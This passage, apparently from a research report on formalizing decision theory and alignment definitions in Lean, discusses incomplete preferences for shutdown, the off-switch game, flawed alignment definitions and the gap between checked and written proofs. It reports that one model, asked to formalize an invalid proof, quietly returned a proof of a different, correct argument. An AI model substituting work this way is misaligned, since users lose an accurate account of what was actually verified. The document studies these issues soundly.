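Whether a missing definition stops a prover depends largely on whether a theorem can test the definition, as in the Jacobian challenge. Axiom Math's prover has solved a version of that challenge on Lean's leaderboard.

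Some missing concepts in decision theory allow a similar test. A formalizer could require a prover's definition of a coherent lower prevision to satisfy Walley's lower envelope theorem. Turner and colleagues' POWER has no comparable test, so a person would have to judge whether a prover's theorem was still about power.

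## Do the existing definitions fit together and fit alignment results?

Lean libraries define preferences, utilities and losses differently, so a theorem from one library often needs converting before it applies in another. Some of the definitions also exclude agents that alignment researchers want to study.

### Preferences that must be complete

In Bei and colleagues' library, a relation R on a set of options is a preference if it meets three conditions:

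- `reflexive : Reflexive R`, or "every option is at least as good as itself";
- `transitive : Transitive R`, or "if a is at least as good as b, and b as c, then a is at least as good as c";
- `total : ∀ a b : A, R a b ∨ R b a`, or "of any two options, one is at least as good as the other".

The third condition excludes incomplete preferences, which Thornley's shutdown proposal relies on. Suppose an agent prefers making three paperclips before an early shutdown to making two, but can't compare either with making eight before a late shutdown. A formalizer might try to satisfy `total` by calling incomparable options equally good. Then two early paperclips are as good as eight late ones, which are as good as three early ones. By transitivity, two early paperclips are at least as good as three, which contradicts the agent's preference for three.

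A better repair is to remove `total` from the definition and assume it only in theorems that need it, such as Arrow's. This would follow Bei and colleagues' own principle of keeping assumptions out of core definitions.

The formalizer would also have to check every definition that mentions a "best" option. When preferences are complete, an option that nothing beats is at least as good as all the others. This can fail when preferences are incomplete. If the agent must choose between three early paperclips and eight late ones, neither option beats the other, but neither is at least as good as the other. If a library defined rational choice as picking an option at least as good as all others, the agent would have no rational choice here.

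### From utilities to losses

Two Lean libraries with theories of choice under uncertainty differ in almost every convention:

| | Mathlib | *Game Theory in Lean4* |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Losses from 0 to ∞, lower is better | Utilities of either sign, higher is better |
| Probabilities | Any measure | Discrete distributions |
| Expected value | Always exists, may be ∞ | May be +∞ or −∞, and doesn't exist if expected gains and losses are both infinite |

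The off-switch game shows what a conversion involves. In the earlier example, the robot's action is worth 10 or −20 with equal probability, shutting down is worth 0, and waiting for the human is worth 5. Waiting lets the decision depend on what the human knows. Mathlib has a lemma that additional data can't raise the Bayes risk (the lowest average loss), which should therefore imply that waiting is never worse than acting or shutting down.

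To apply the lemma, we convert each value to a loss by subtracting it from an upper bound, here 10. Acting then has a loss of 0 or 30, and shutting down has a loss of 10. The lowest average loss is 10 without the human's knowledge and 5 with it, so the lemma gives 5 ≤ 10. Subtracting both sides from 10 converts the losses back to values and gives 5 ≥ 0, which means that waiting is worth at least as much as shutting down.

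The choice of bound matters because Mathlib's usual function from real numbers to this range, `ENNReal.ofReal`, turns every negative number into 0. If a formalizer uses the negated value as the loss, this function gives acting a loss of 0 or 20 and shutting down a loss of 0. The lowest average loss is then 0 with or without the human's knowledge, so waiting appears to have no benefit, and Lean would not report an error.

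A bound that varies with the state causes a subtler error. Suppose we subtract each value from the best one available in that state, which is 10 in the good state and 0 in the bad one. This changes which rule has the lowest worst-case loss, but not which has the lowest average loss. A robot that can't ask anyone minimizes its worst-case loss by shutting down under the constant bound, but by acting with probability ⅓ under the varying one.

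The conversion fails if the action's value has no upper limit. In the other direction, a Mathlib theorem about a continuously distributed value has no counterpart in the core of *Game Theory in Lean4*.

Some definitions fit alignment work better than their names suggest. Mathlib's minimax risk takes the worst case over parameters. If each parameter stands for one measure in a credal set, the definition gives the worst-case rule that an infra-Bayesian agent uses for a single decision. Given a choice between betting on red or black in Ellsberg's urn, this rule selects red, which has a ⅔ chance of losing under every measure. The definition does not cover the infra-Bayesian update.

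### Li's alignment definitions

Li's 2025 paper on the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem also offers Lean definitions as a foundation for AI alignment. The faults in these definitions illustrate the main ways that code accepted by the kernel can mislead readers.

The structure `AlignedAIPreferences` describes an AI system whose preferences satisfy Li's axioms and some further conditions. But Li's continuity axiom allows only agents who are indifferent between all lotteries. Every "aligned" AI in this sense is therefore indifferent between a catastrophe and anything else. A theorem that assumed an aligned AI with at least one strict preference would be vacuously true, because nothing could satisfy its assumptions.

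Repairing the continuity axiom would expose a worse problem in the condition that the AI defers to people:

`(∀ r, humanPrefs p r → humanPrefs q r) → pref p q`

The code requires the AI to rank p at least as high as q if people prefer q to everything they consider worse than p. Li's English explanation swaps p and q. For example, suppose people prefer a cure to a placebo and their preferences are transitive. They then prefer the cure to everything they consider worse than the placebo, so the code requires the AI to rank the placebo at least as high as the cure. If people and the AI both rank lotteries by expected utility, the code allows only an AI that is indifferent between all lotteries or ranks them in exactly the opposite order to people.

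The safety condition is too weak. It requires that for every lottery p with some chance of catastrophe, there is a lottery q that the AI ranks at least as high. Since q can be p itself, even an AI that seeks catastrophes meets the condition.

Requiring q to be strictly better would not help much. Suppose an AI assigns utility 1 to a cure, 0.5 to the status quo and 0 to a catastrophe. It ranks a guaranteed cure above every lottery that risks catastrophe, so it passes the stricter test. But it still prefers a 60% chance of a cure and a 40% chance of catastrophe to the status quo. Requiring the AI to prefer every safe lottery to every risky one would contradict even the standard continuity axiom, unless the AI is indifferent between all safe outcomes.

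Li also assumes as an axiom that if a reward model fits a nonempty dataset of human comparisons with no direct contradictions, its preferences are complete and transitive. A reward model here consists of a utility function and a preference relation, which by default compares expected utilities. With that default, the claim is trivial and doesn't depend on the data, because any two numbers are comparable.

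However, Lean lets a user replace a default. For example, a dataset may contain one comparison, p over q, and a model's relation may hold for that pair only. The model fits the data, but its relation is not complete because it doesn't rank p as at least as good as itself. The axiom implies that the relation is complete, so the axiom as printed is false, and anyone who uses it can prove any statement.

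Finally, a lemma states that safe exploration policies satisfy the axioms of rational preference (again only completeness and transitivity). Li's definition of a safe exploration policy already includes a proof of this, which the lemma just returns. The property is true here anyway, but the same pattern can hide a missing proof.

### Checks on meaning

An axiom audit would flag only one of these problems, the axiom about reward learning. *Axiom-Audited Trustworthy Formalization of Game-Theoretic Commitment in Lean* automates such audits. Its build checks the output of `#print axioms` for all 56 declarations and fails if any declaration's list of axioms changes.

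The project also has one assumption that Lean can't verify, which is that a player's attestation truthfully reflects its intentions. It states this assumption separately and gives one example that satisfies it and one that doesn't. Li's definitions would fail the same test, because under them no aligned AI can have a strict preference and no AI can violate the safety condition. An AI prover could easily produce such examples for any new definition, and a person can usually see at once whether they make sense.

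Someone also has to compare the hypotheses with the original text. *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol formalized almost the entire paper in eight days. By the second day, this had revealed gaps in the proofs that several AI reviews had missed. But a comparison with the manuscript after the eight days showed that part of the main theorem still relied on hypotheses that nobody had derived from the paper's assumptions. Further work removed them.

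*PaperFormalizer* helps authors make this comparison by showing each hypothesis of a Lean theorem next to the assumption it formalizes and marking anything the paper doesn't state. An author can then check a theorem without reading its proof. In one paper on neural causal models, the system proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired, though neither was a main result.

For *Copying along Arithmetic Progressions Cannot Simulate Interleaving with Polylogarithmic Loss* (2026), AI agents found the proofs and wrote the Lean code, and the author checked the main definitions and statements. This division of labor seems good for alignment theorems, whose statements are usually much shorter than their proofs. The project's documentation lists where the formal statements differ from the text, for example by giving explicit constants. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical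 Proofs* (2026) ties its findings to one dated manuscript and one version of the code, which is sensible because either can change later.

Language models can do some of the matching. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) describes a tool that retrieves a short list of Lean candidates for each definition and theorem in a paper, then uses a model to judge whether any of them has the same meaning. This is a good way to find results nobody has formalized, but less reliable as a final check. In Ilin's archive, repeated model reviews of the same contribution often disagreed. Thorough reviews are also expensive. The median estimated price was $0.20 for the archive's older reviews and $89 for six newer ones that covered large contributions in portions. By September 2026 the maintainers had switched the review service off.

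### When the Lean proof differs from the written one

Even with a faithful statement, a Lean proof may not follow the argument in the paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a simple example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. The polynomial x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra an invalid proof of this, based on the incorrect factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. The model returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's acceptance of that proof is therefore not evidence that the submitted proof was correct.

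They found similar differences in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean version uses m + 5. Both arguments sum infinitely many terms, which shrink like 1/|k|³ in the paper and 1/|k|⁴ in Lean. A bound on the pressure and the method of proving it also differ.

Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and the differences don't affect the main theorem, which has a complete Lean proof. In Coretto's summary, they object that the Lean theorem establishes less than the paper claims, but their two detailed examples are intermediate estimates. Anyone who wants to reuse such an estimate should take it from the Lean code or check the paper's proof of it.

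Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving ambiguities in mathematical writing is, in general, harder than the halting problem. This rules out a program that translates every text faithfully, but it doesn't prevent people from checking a particular translation.

Many AI-generated results have no Lean version. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's public mathematics repository have been formalized.

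### Keeping proofs working

Lean and Mathlib change often, and a new release can break an existing proof by renaming a lemma, changing a definition or altering what a tactic does. The proof still works on the version it was written for, which is Lean 4.31.0 for Axiom Math's proofs in *Record compositions of alternating permutations and noncommutative symmetric functions* (2026).

Combining projects is difficult because one proof can use two packages only if both work with the same version. Coretto found that the recent Lean libraries for statistics used six different versions between them.

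Ilin's records, in the table, show how many projects in the archive stopped compiling at each upgrade ("rc" marks a release candidate, a trial version).

| New Lean version | Projects tested | Stopped compiling |
|---|---|---|
| 4.31.0-rc1 | 59 | 44 (75%) |
| 4.32.0-rc1 | 91 | 58 (64%) |
| 4.33.0-rc1 | 143 | 100 (70%) |
| 4.33.0-rc2 | 145 | 19 (13%) |
| 4.34.0-rc1 | 148 | 3 (2%) |
| 4.34.0 | 191 | 97 (51%) |

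The repairs are usually small. For the last upgrade, AI agents ran one repair job per broken project, and 95 of the 97 succeeded, though the combined archive then needed further work. The changes totaled about 6,000 lines in an archive of 3.2 million.

A repair can also change what a theorem means. Ilin reports that this upgrade strengthened some auxiliary hypotheses, including ones about measurability. A stronger hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, and the successful build doesn't show that every statement kept its meaning. For important theorems, maintainers could keep the statements in a separate file that agents can't edit and run Lean's comparator after every upgrade. A person would still need to read any changes to the definitions.

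### Human review or AI maintenance?

Mathlib accepts AI-assisted contributions if the contributors disclose the AI use, understand the work and can justify it. Human reviewers still check every contribution. This slows the library's growth, but many later theorems may depend on a definition, so an early mistake can take a lot of work to correct. Shared definitions also spare users most of the conversions described above.

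Ilin's archive prioritizes speed and upkeep. Of its 211 projects in September 2026, AI wrote the proofs for 102, people wrote them for 70, and the other 39 were mixed. It had more code than Mathlib's 2.3 million lines. Besides Nash's and Aumann's theorems, it includes Zhang's reinforcement learning results and the Formal Learning Theory Kernel. Agents keep all of these on one version of Lean, so a new proof can import any of them together. But the projects were developed independently, so a proof that combines them may still have to translate between their definitions.

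Other projects fall in between. In Tau Ceti, AI systems write and review the mathematics, but people write the roadmaps, and contributions have to fit together. The Palomar registry stores checked versions of separate projects and leaves it to the authors to submit updates.

For alignment theorems, humans should probably review the definitions and statements while AI maintains the proofs. If an agent breaks a proof, the kernel rejects it, but no automatic check reliably catches a bad definition. Li's definition of aligned preferences is only about twenty lines, and a careful reader could have found the reversed deference condition in a few minutes.
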